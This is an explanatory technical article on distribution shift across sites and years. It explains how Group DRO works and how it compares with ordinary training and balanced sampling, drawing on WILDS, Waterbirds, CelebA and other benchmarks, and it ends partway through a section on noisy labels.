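# Group DRO, CORAL and MMD under spatial and temporal distribution shift: how they work and how they compare with ordinary training

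## What changes between places and years, and what is domain generalisation?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is used on. Place and time cause much of it. Developers train a model on records from the hospitals, camera sites, countries or years they have, then apply it elsewhere or later, and its accuracy usually falls. Group DRO, CORAL and MMD are training methods meant to limit that fall, and all three use each training example's recorded site or date.

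A model can be much less accurate on data from a hospital it wasn't trained on. For *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to tell whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The slides came from five hospitals in the Netherlands, and the network trained on three of them. It correctly classified 93.2% of held-out patches from those three hospitals, but only 70.3% from another hospital, whose slides looked the most different. Half of the patches contain tumour, so random guessing would get 50%. Earlier work attributes most of the variation between hospitals in data like these to laboratories staining tissue in slightly different colours.

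### Domains and ordinary training

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution: one hospital, one camera, one country, one year. (Work on Group DRO uses the word "group" for the same thing.) Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label, $f$ for the model and $\ell(f(x),y)$ for the loss, a number that grows with the error of the prediction. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the $f$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples:

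$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

This formula doesn't use domain labels, but the size of each domain still affects the result. If domain $d$ supplied $n_d$ of the $n$ examples and the model's average loss on them is $R_d$, the formula equals $\sum_d (n_d/n)R_d$. A hospital with 2% of the patches therefore gets 2% of the weight, so a model can do badly there with little effect on the objective.

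*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) splits the model into a featuriser and a classifier. The featuriser turns an input into a list of numbers, called the feature vector, and the classifier turns that vector into a prediction. In a typical image network, the classifier is the last layer and the featuriser is everything before it. CORAL and MMD act on the feature vectors, while Group DRO needs only the losses.

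### New domains, or old ones in new proportions

Koh and colleagues treat training data and test data as two mixtures of the same list of domains:

$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d,\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d$$

Here $P_d$ is the fixed distribution of inputs and labels in domain $d$, and the weights $q_d$ are the domains' shares, which change. A weight of zero means the domain is absent.

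In domain generalisation, none of the test domains appeared in training, as with the fifth hospital. Researchers usually report average accuracy over these new domains. In subpopulation shift, all the test domains appeared in training, but in different proportions. Researchers then usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the domain where the model does worst. Suppose a model is right on 60% of images from the Americas and 30% of images from Africa. Its overall accuracy is 57% on a test set with nine American images for every African one, but 45% on a test set with equal numbers, although the model and its accuracy on each continent have not changed.

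Many real problems involve both new domains and familiar ones. In the land-use part of WILDS, the model sorts satellite images into 62 categories of building and land. It trains on images from before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 onwards. All five world regions in the test also appear in the training data, with the fewest images from Africa and Oceania. The main score is therefore accuracy in the worst region in the later years.

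Unsupervised domain adaptation is easier than domain generalisation because developers have unlabelled data from the test domain during training. Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with hospitals in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*. In adaptation, the target hospital can supply slides that no pathologist has annotated, while in generalisation, nobody knows in advance which hospital will use the model. The first situation is fairly common, since slides are cheaper to scan than to annotate. But adaptation prepares the model for a particular target, so it is poorly suited to tasks such as mapping crops across a whole continent.

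| Setting | Test domains | Test-domain data available in training | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | All new | None | Average accuracy |
| Subpopulation shift | All familiar, in other proportions | Labelled, sometimes very few | Worst-group accuracy |
| Hybrid (land use) | New years, familiar regions | None from the new years | Worst region in the new years |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Known in advance | Unlabelled | Accuracy on the target |

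As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, a domain generalisation method has to assume that something stays the same across the training domains and the test domain, because it has no data from the test domain. Methods differ mainly in what they assume.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The mixture describes only which domains are present. The standard terminology classifies differences between domains by which part of the joint distribution of $x$ and $y$ changes.

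Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, $P(x)$, while the relation between input and label, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. Tissue staining is a spatial example, because the colours differ between hospitals but a pathologist would still give the same diagnosis. A temporal example is the WorldView-3 satellite sensor, which came online in 2014, partway through the period the land-use data covers. Koh and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in accuracy at that point and found none, so a visible change in the inputs does not necessarily reduce accuracy much.

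Label shift is a change in how common each label is, $P(y)$, while the distribution of inputs for each label, $P(x\mid y)$, stays the same. In the land-use data, African images contain far fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes than images from elsewhere, though this is not a pure case because the homes surely look different too. Label shift can also happen over time. A model that tags news headlines would face it in an election year if politics took a larger share of the headlines and political headlines read as before.

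Concept shift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$, so the same input now has a different correct answer. Researchers have used metal roofs as a sign of a wealthier household in Kenya and Uganda, but Koh and colleagues warn that in other countries a metal roof may indicate a poorer one. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of shifts over time, gives the example of a model that predicts a preprint's subject from its title. The phrase "neural network attack" once indicated a paper on computer security, and later more often one on machine learning.

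Which kind of shift dominates depends on the data. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* that covariate shift dominates in images, because people label the same picture the same way wherever they are. They argue that concept shift dominates in tables of census or health data, because the tables leave out variables that matter. For example, two people of the same age and schooling can have different chances of a job in different states for reasons the table doesn't record.

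### Why a later year is not just another site

A new site can lie within the range of the training sites. If training includes enough hospitals, the next hospital's scanner and stain may well resemble some of theirs, and the task is then closer to interpolation. The wildlife-camera part of WILDS splits 323 cameras at random between training and testing, so the two sets are roughly interchangeable. Performance still fell by about a third, so overall similarity does not guarantee a good result at each new camera.

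Distance also matters, though not equally for every task. Brood, Dumeur and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Generalization of Satellite Image Time Series Foundation Models*, tested models on 18 transfers between European regions. The loss of accuracy grew with distance for crop types, but for tree species it was large even between the two closest regions.

A model applied to a later year has to extrapolate beyond all its training years. *FreKoo++* (2026) defines temporal domain generalisation as learning from domains in chronological order, $D_{t_1},\dots,D_{t_T}$, a model that works on the next domain, $D_{t_{T+1}}$, without seeing any data from it. The order is useful because a gradual trend might continue, though it might also stop. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) point out in *Temporal Generalization* that without strong assumptions about how the data evolve, the future can differ arbitrarily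 from the past. The land-use model's average accuracy was 59.7% on images from the same period as its training data, 53.0% on images from 2016 onwards, and 48.1% on those from 2017, the last year in the data.

*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. Its classifiers, trained on a single year's images to find cropland in one American state, stayed accurate across 2018 to 2023. Telling cropland from everything else in one place over six years is a fairly stable task, so the result is probably due more to the task than to any general stability over time.

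Years also lack the natural boundaries that hospitals have. Yao and colleagues note that two consecutive periods may have the same distribution, and they had to build domains by sliding a window along the timeline. Place and time can also interact to produce a gap in accuracy that neither produces alone. On images from before 2013, the land-use model was right 69.1% of the time in Africa, better than in Europe, Asia or the Americas. On later images, it was right 32.3% of the time in Africa and at least 55% everywhere else.

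### Why random splits mislead

The usual way to estimate a model's accuracy is to shuffle the data, train on most of it and test on the rest. This works if the examples are independent, but examples from the same site or month are not.

*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) gives a simple example. Engineers have 200 soundings of the ground, 40 from each of five sites, and want to find soil layers that could liquefy in an earthquake. A random split puts about 32 soundings from each site in the training set and 8 in the test set. The classifier scores 92%. But every test sounding has neighbours from its own site in the training set, so the score only estimates accuracy on new soundings from those five sites, and the accuracy at a sixth site is unknown.

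Estimates of a model's performance can differ greatly depending on how the data are split into training and test sets. In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) describe a study of forest biomass in central Africa in which the share of variance explained by the model ranged from 0.53 down to 0.14 when only the split changed. For a global map of soil nematodes, the estimate was 0.46 with random splits and 0.19 with splits that kept test points away from training points.

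Medical images have the same weakness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of ten large pathology models by De Jong and colleagues, who could identify a slide's medical centre with 93–99% accuracy from the features of all but one model. Where centres differ in how often they see a disease, a model can use the centre as a clue, which raises its score on a random split. Even the tumour detector's 93.2% is somewhat suspect, since its test patches came from the same 30 slides as its training patches.

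Randomly splitting dated data puts training examples both before and after each test example. The model then fills gaps within a known period, which is a different task from predicting the next period.

The remedy is to hold out whole sites or whole years, to match the intended use. *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World* (2025) describes how the developers of WorldCereal, a system for mapping crops worldwide, removed the latest labelled year from training and tested on it, and also tested on unseen regions. But if the training points already cover the mapped area evenly, holding out large blocks tests the model on extrapolation that the map doesn't require, and the estimated accuracy is too low. Linnenbrink and colleagues see a continuum between the two cases and recommend splits in which the distance from test points to training points matches the distance from mapped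 locations to training points.

### How to measure the drop

Suppose a model scores 90% in the region where it was trained and 75% in a new region. Some of the 15-point drop may come from the new region's data being harder, rather than from the shift. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that counts wheat heads in photographs, trained on fields in Europe and tested on fields in North America. Dense wheat is hard to count, so if the test fields were denser, even a model trained on North American fields would score lower there.

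The fair comparison therefore holds the evaluation data fixed and changes the training data. Ideally it sets the original model against one that trained on an equally large set from the test domain. Such a set rarely exists, so Koh and colleagues mix some test-domain data into the training set instead and evaluate on what is left. For the land-use model this gives:

| Accuracy (%) | Trained and tested before 2013 | Trained before 2013, tested from 2016 | Trained on both periods, tested from 2016 |
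|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 59.7 | 53.0 | 57.4 |
| Worst region | 58.3 | 32.3 | 48.6 |

The naive drop in the worst region shrinks from 26.0 points to 16.3, and the drop in average accuracy shrinks from 6.7 points to 4.4. These smaller figures may be slight underestimates, since the mixed model has to fit both periods at once. For the tumour detector, moving a single slide from the new hospital into training raised accuracy on that hospital's other nine slides from 71.0% to 82.9%. One slide is very little training data, so the shift probably lowers accuracy by more than those 12 points.

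Comparisons across hospitals can come close to isolating the effect of changing sites. Vardi and colleagues used each hospital for both training and testing, so differences in difficulty between hospitals largely cancel out. With one large pre-trained model, accuracy at distinguishing two types of lung cancer was 82.7% when training and test patches came from the same hospital and 78.8% when they came from different ones. With another model and two types of kidney cancer, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.0%.

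Other published gaps are harder to interpret. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 0.65 in the United States and 0.40 in Europe, but each continent had its own reference map, so the gap partly reflects differences between the maps. The timing of the satellite images was one clear cause, since accuracy collapsed where their dates did not fit the local growing season.

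With a modest number of labelled examples from the new domain, it is possible to go further and ask what kind of shift caused the drop. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from a model that predicts employment. It trains in West Virginia, where it is right 70% of the time, and gets 61% in Maryland. Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the new one, and $S$ a distribution over the kinds of input that are common in both. Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$ under the old and the new relation between input and label. Then

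$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The first term is large if Maryland has more of the people for whom the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia, and reweighting the training data may then be enough. The second term measures concept shift, which means that similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states. Correcting it requires new labels or extra variables. The third term covers kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia, and the solution is to collect data on them.

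### What the three methods try to do

Group DRO minimises the loss on whichever training domain currently has the highest loss. CORAL adds a penalty to the ERM loss for differences between domains in the covariances, and usually the means, of their feature vectors. MMD also adds a penalty, based on a kernel distance that can compare whole feature distributions. Group DRO was designed for subpopulation shift and CORAL for unsupervised domain adaptation. Neither was designed for domain generalisation, which may be part of the reason Koh and colleagues found that neither generally beat ERM.

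## How does Group DRO work, and why does it need strong regularisation?

Ordinary training gives each group a fixed weight based on its share of the data, whereas Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) raises a group's weight while its loss is high. The best-known version comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Unlike some less demanding corrections, it needs a group label for every training and validation example, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out. This can require a lot of annotation if the groups are, say, kinds of image background, but sites and dates are usually already recorded.

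### From every mixture to the worst group

Suppose there are $m$ groups, and let $R_d(\theta)$ be the expected loss on group $d$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. A future test set may mix the groups in any proportions $q_1,\dots,q_m$ that are non-negative and add up to one. The set of all such proportions is the simplex, $\Delta_m$. For three groups it is a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one group. A developer who doesn't know the future proportions can look for the model that does best under the worst of them:

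$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q\in\Delta_m}\ \sum_{d=1}^{m} q_d R_d(\theta)$$

For a given model, the sum is a weighted average of $m$ numbers, so it can't exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest when $q$ puts all its weight on that group. In geometric terms, a linear function on a simplex always reaches its maximum at a corner. The problem therefore becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{d}\ R_d(\theta)$$

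If a model's losses at three hospitals are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, an equal mixture of their patients gives a loss of 0.5, and no mixture gives more than 0.9. If retraining brings all three losses to 0.3 or below, the expected loss is at most 0.3 for every mixture of the three. This guarantee doesn't extend to a new hospital whose data are not such a mixture.

Other kinds of distributionally robust optimisation protect against much larger sets of test distributions. *Contextures* (2025) gives the example of minimising the loss on the worst-predicted fraction $\alpha$ of the data, whatever group the examples come from. Another common approach is to protect against every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. Sagawa and colleagues warn that sets this broad can contain implausible distributions, and that training against them makes the model too pessimistic. Group DRO lets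 only the proportions of the groups vary, which keeps its worst case realistic, but the developer has to choose the right groups.

### The algorithm

Finding the worst group exactly would mean going through all the training data before each step. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight $q_d$ for each group and update the weights and the model in turn. One round goes as follows:

1. Pick a group $d$ at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw a training example $(x,y)$ from it.
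2. Multiply that group's weight $q_d$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Change the model's parameters by $-\eta_\theta\, q_d\,\nabla_\theta \ell$, which is an ordinary gradient step scaled by the group's weight.

The multiplication in step 2 is an exponentiated-gradient step. The derivative of $\sum_d q_dR_d$ with respect to $q_d$ is $R_d$, so to increase the sum, the step raises each weight according to its group's loss. Multiplying by an exponential keeps every weight positive.

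The effect is easier to follow if all groups update together. Take the three hospitals with losses 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, equal starting weights and $\eta_q=0.5$. The multipliers are $e^{0.1}\approx1.105$, $e^{0.2}\approx1.221$ and $e^{0.45}\approx1.568$. Dividing each by their sum, 3.895, gives new weights of about 0.28, 0.31 and 0.40. If the losses stayed the same, further updates would give:

| Updates | Weight of hospital with loss 0.2 | Weight of hospital with loss 0.4 | Weight of hospital with loss 0.9 |
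|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

The rescaling cancels when one weight is divided by another. For two groups $a$ and $b$ that start with equal weights and keep a constant gap in loss, the ratio after $t$ updates is

$$\frac{q_a^{(t)}}{q_b^{(t)}}=\exp\big(\eta_q\,t\,(R_a-R_b)\big)$$

so it grows exponentially. Here the worst hospital's weight is about 33 times the best one's after ten updates and about 1,100 times after twenty.

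Normally the losses change during training. As the hospital with the highest loss gains weight, its examples have more influence on the model's updates, and its loss should fall. Once another hospital has a higher loss, that one starts to gain weight. At the solution, only groups tied for the highest loss can have any weight, because moving weight to one of them from a lower-loss group would increase the weighted sum of losses. But if the model can't learn anything that closes the gap, the weight keeps moving to one group.

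An earlier algorithm selected the group with the worst average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, so they used the gradual update instead. For the same number of passes through the data, training with the gradual update takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

### What the theory guarantees

The guarantee holds for convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global one. Logistic regression has a convex loss, and neural networks don't. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which the worst-group loss of the average model over $T$ rounds exceeds the lowest achievable worst-group loss. Sagawa and colleagues prove that

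$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T]\le 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}}$$

where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. It also grows with the number of groups, and reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $m^2\log m/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

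Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, reduce this to $m\log m/\varepsilon^2$. They attribute the extra factor of $m$ to noisy gradients, because one example from one random group is used to represent all $m$ groups. They either draw an example from every group in each round or use a bandit algorithm, which learns which option is worst while observing only one at a time. With 200 cameras as groups, the bound on the number of examples falls by a factor of 200. No algorithm can do much better, since the known lower limit is of order $m/\varepsilon^2$.

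These results assume that the algorithm can draw unlimited examples from each group, but a small hospital has few. Zhang and colleagues also analyse the case where each group $d$ has its own number of examples, $n_d$, and the algorithm draws larger batches from larger groups. The excess loss on group $d$ then shrinks roughly as $1/n_{\min}+1/\sqrt{n_d}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. If the smallest hospital has 100 patches, every hospital with up to 10,000 patches gets close to the rate it would have if the model trained on that hospital alone.

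Earlier algorithms took either one example per round or one from every group. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) allows the number to vary from round to round, as it might when pathologists label more slides in some weeks than in others. With any fixed number per round, the total number of examples needed is still of order $m\log m/\varepsilon^2$. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that the total can be smaller if only a few groups are difficult. The algorithm can concentrate its sampling on the groups with clearly higher losses, so the number of those groups replaces $m$ in the bound.

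### Why it does nothing for a network that fits all its training data

All these bounds concern minimising the objective, which is easy for a large neural network. Such a network can often classify every training example correctly, with a loss close to zero. The average and the maximum of the groups' training losses are then also close to zero, so the same network is optimal for both ERM and Group DRO. The algorithm also stops updating, because multiplying a group's weight by $\exp(0)$ leaves it unchanged and a loss at its minimum has no gradient. If the network does badly on one group in the test set, the cause is poor generalisation from that group's training examples, which the training losses do not show.

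Sagawa and colleagues tested this on three datasets with spurious correlations, meaning patterns that hold for most training examples but fail in some groups. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Waterbirds contains images of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and only 56 show waterbirds on land. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" appear with contradictions so often that a model can use them as a shortcut. Each combination of label and attribute, such as blond men, forms a group. These groups are not sites or years, but a small group with an unusual pattern poses the same problem as a small, unusual hospital.

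The networks were ResNet50 for images and BERT for text. With the usual settings and training to convergence, ERM's worst-group training accuracy was at least 99.9%. On the test sets, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% for both ERM and Group DRO on CelebA, and 65.7% for ERM and 66.4% for Group DRO on MultiNLI. The gap was larger on Waterbirds, at 60.0% for ERM and 76.9% for Group DRO, although both fitted the training set perfectly. Many different networks can have zero training loss, so the group weights used during training may still affect which one it reaches.

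Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that in some models even this effect disappears. They study any method that repeatedly assigns weights to the training examples and minimises the weighted loss, which includes Group DRO. For a linear model with squared loss, one step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_i w_i^{(t)}x_i\,\big(\theta^{(t)}\!\cdot x_i-y_i\big)$$

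Each step adds a combination of the training inputs $x_i$ to the parameters, whatever the weights $w_i$. The parameters can therefore only move within the space those inputs span. If the model has more parameters than there are examples, and the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits all the labels. Every weighting that reaches zero training error ends there, and so does ERM. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and Group DRO all converged to the same linear model.

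The result extends to very wide neural networks, provided that the example weights settle at positive values and training goes on indefinitely. Ordinary networks have limited width and train for a limited time, so the Waterbirds results don't contradict the theorem.

Fixed importance weights show a similar pattern. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that their influence fades as an unregularised network trains for longer. L2 regularisation and batch normalisation (a rescaling of the network's internal activations) restored some of that influence, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), confirmed that the influence fades but found that L2 regularisation helped only when the training data were balanced.

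### Strong L2 penalties and early stopping

Group weights matter only if something stops the network from fitting every training example. Zhai and colleagues show that regularisation must be strong enough to noticeably lower training performance, or the final model will still be close to the one from ERM.

An L2 penalty adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared parameters. This discourages large parameters. The default for ResNet50 is $\lambda=0.0001$. Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds, 1,000 and 10,000 times the default. They also tried early stopping, ending training after one pass through the images or three passes through the MultiNLI text.

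| Test accuracy (%) | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong L2 penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
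| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Regularising ERM lowered worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty reduced it from 60.0% to 21.3%. When a network can't fit every training example, its average loss is lowest if the errors fall on a small group. Blond men make up less than 1% of the CelebA training set, so misclassifying them all would lower average accuracy by less than one point. With the strong L2 penalty, ERM correctly classified only 40.4% of the *training* images in its worst group. Group DRO correctly classified 93.4%, because errors there raised that group's weight.

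The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy within each group, so good accuracy on the worst group's training images carried over to its test images. Group DRO needs both effects. Its weights have no errors to act on unless the model is regularised, but regularisation alone pushes the errors onto the smallest groups.

A larger L2 penalty doesn't always help. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven values from 0.01 to 10, and none gave better worst-group accuracy than using no penalty. Early stopping did help there. Early-stopped group DRO had slightly lower average accuracy than early-stopped ERM, by 0.6 to 2.8 points across the three datasets.

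### Adjusting for group size

Even with strong regularisation, small groups overfit more. On Waterbirds with the strong L2 penalty, Group DRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Two groups with the same training loss can thus have very different test losses. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a rough estimate of this gap to each group's training loss $\hat R_d$:

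$$\min_\theta\ \max_d\left\{\hat R_d(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_d}}\right\}$$

$n_d$ is the number of training examples in the group, and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. The square root comes from statistical bounds on overfitting, which often shrink with the square root of the sample size. With $C=2$, the added term is about 0.27 for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498 images. The small group therefore counts as worse than the largest group until its training loss is about 0.23 lower.

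The added term doesn't depend on $\theta$, so its gradient is zero and it affects the model only through the group weights. Under ERM, it would add a constant to the average loss and have no effect on training.

On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The gain on CelebA was smaller, from 86.7% to 87.8%, probably because its groups already had similar gaps between training and test accuracy. Setting $C$ too high overcompensates, and with $C=4$ on Waterbirds, the adjustment improved performance on the small groups but worsened it on the large ones.

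### Would fixed weights do as well?

A simpler way to help small groups is importance weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a fixed number. This number is usually one divided by the group's share of the data, so that every group counts equally. Balanced sampling, which draws examples from each group with equal probability, has the same effect on average.

For convex losses, there is always a fixed set of group weights for which minimising the weighted loss gives the Group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues prove this by treating the problem as a game in which the model minimises the loss and the group weights maximise it. Under mild conditions, this convex game has a saddle point, a pair $(\theta^*,q^*)$ at which neither side can improve. The model $\theta^*$ then minimises the loss weighted by $q^*$. But a developer doesn't know $q^*$ in advance, and finding it is as hard as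 solving the Group DRO problem.

With non-convex losses, suitable weights may not exist. A simplified version of Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample has two training examples and three possible models:

| | Loss on example 1 | Loss on example 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Group DRO selects the compromise, but no fixed weighting of the examples does. The compromise's weighted loss is 0.6 under any weights that add up to one. If example 1 has a weight of at least one half, model A's weighted loss is at most 0.5, and otherwise model B's is below 0.5.

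In practice, the gap between balanced sampling and Group DRO varied by dataset. Sagawa and colleagues compared both with ERM, tuning the L2 penalty and stopping point for each method. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for balanced sampling and 91.4% for Group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI, they were 66.4%, 64.8% and 77.7%, so balanced sampling did worse than ERM.

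So most of Group DRO's advantage over ERM on the image datasets came from balancing the groups. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) examined this more closely by trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method and running each combination five times. Besides balanced sampling, they tested subsampling, which cuts every group down to the size of the smallest before training. They also included CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments.

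| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | Balanced sampling | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |

Idrissi and colleagues found no significant difference between Group DRO and the two ways of balancing on three of the four datasets. ERM also did far better than in the 2019 experiments, with 79.7% on CelebA instead of 47.8%. This is probably largely because they searched over learning rate, batch size and L2 penalty for every method and kept the runs with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Comparisons with a lightly tuned ERM can therefore make Group DRO look better than it is.

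Subsampling competes well with Group DRO even though it discards much of the training data. On CelebA it keeps four groups of 1,387 images, or about 3% of the training set. Each pass through the data took about 5 minutes, compared with 39 for Group DRO. Subsampling also hardly depends on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only a weak L2 penalty and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 10.3 for Group DRO and 12 for balanced sampling.

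In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, with extra weight on the small groups. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. The widest ones fitted the training set perfectly, but their worst-group test error was above 60%. The paper's explanation is that a network can fit every training example in two ways. It can learn the real signal and memorise the examples where that signal is unclear, or learn the shortcut and memorise the examples where the shortcut fails. If the shortcut is right for 90% of 3,000 training examples, the second way means memorising only 300. Training tends towards solutions with less memorisation, and putting extra weight on those 300 examples doesn't change their share of the training set. Subsampling increases their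 share by removing most of the examples for which the shortcut works. In simulations with groups of equal size, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group.

The exception in Idrissi and colleagues' results is MultiNLI, where Group DRO led by more than eight points. Negation words appear in only about 7% of its training examples, so the shortcut helps only occasionally and the model has to learn much else. Subsampling keeps about 9,000 of the 206,000 sentence pairs, and the loss of information outweighs the benefit of removing the shortcut. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that Group DRO does better because it increases a group's weight only as much as the group losses require. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one dataset.

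The usual fixed weights may also be a weak baseline. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) derives weights for networks in which only the last layer is retrained, taking into account how many parameters that layer has relative to the amount of data. These weights did better than inverse-frequency weights on image tasks, so choosing fixed weights more carefully might remove part of Group DRO's lead over them.

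### Toxic comments, and the choice of groups

CivilComments, also part of WILDS, is the benchmark's clearest case of subpopulation shift. Koh and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on 16 groups of comments: the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. ERM classified 92.2% of all test comments correctly, but only 56.0% in its worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%.

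Simpler methods achieved most of that 14-point gain. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally, without any information about identities, reached 69.2%. This is 0.8 points below Group DRO, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Group DRO had a larger advantage over balanced sampling, 70.0% to 66.2%, when both used the same four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions Black identity.

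Those four groups are much coarser than the 16 in the evaluation. Koh and colleagues also tried 512 groups, one for each combination of toxicity and the eight identities, and got a similar result. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, making 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the original groups and 37.8% for ERM.

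*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compares many ways of grouping the data in CelebA, CivilComments and other datasets. Some groupings raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy, while others lowered it below the baseline and widened the gap between the best and worst groups. The obvious way to group spatial data is by recorded site, but this can hide a problem that all sites share. If a model does badly on one kind of tumour at every hospital, the hospitals' average losses may be nearly equal, and Group DRO would then barely change their weights.

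### Noisy labels and runaway weights

A group with a high loss doesn't always need more weight in training. Suppose the pathologists at hospital A often disagree, so no model can achieve a loss below 0.50 there, while hospital B has clean labels. One model has losses of 0.50 at A and 0.40 at B, and another has 0.53 at A and 0.05 at B. Most people would choose the second, but Group DRO selects the first because its highest loss is slightly lower.

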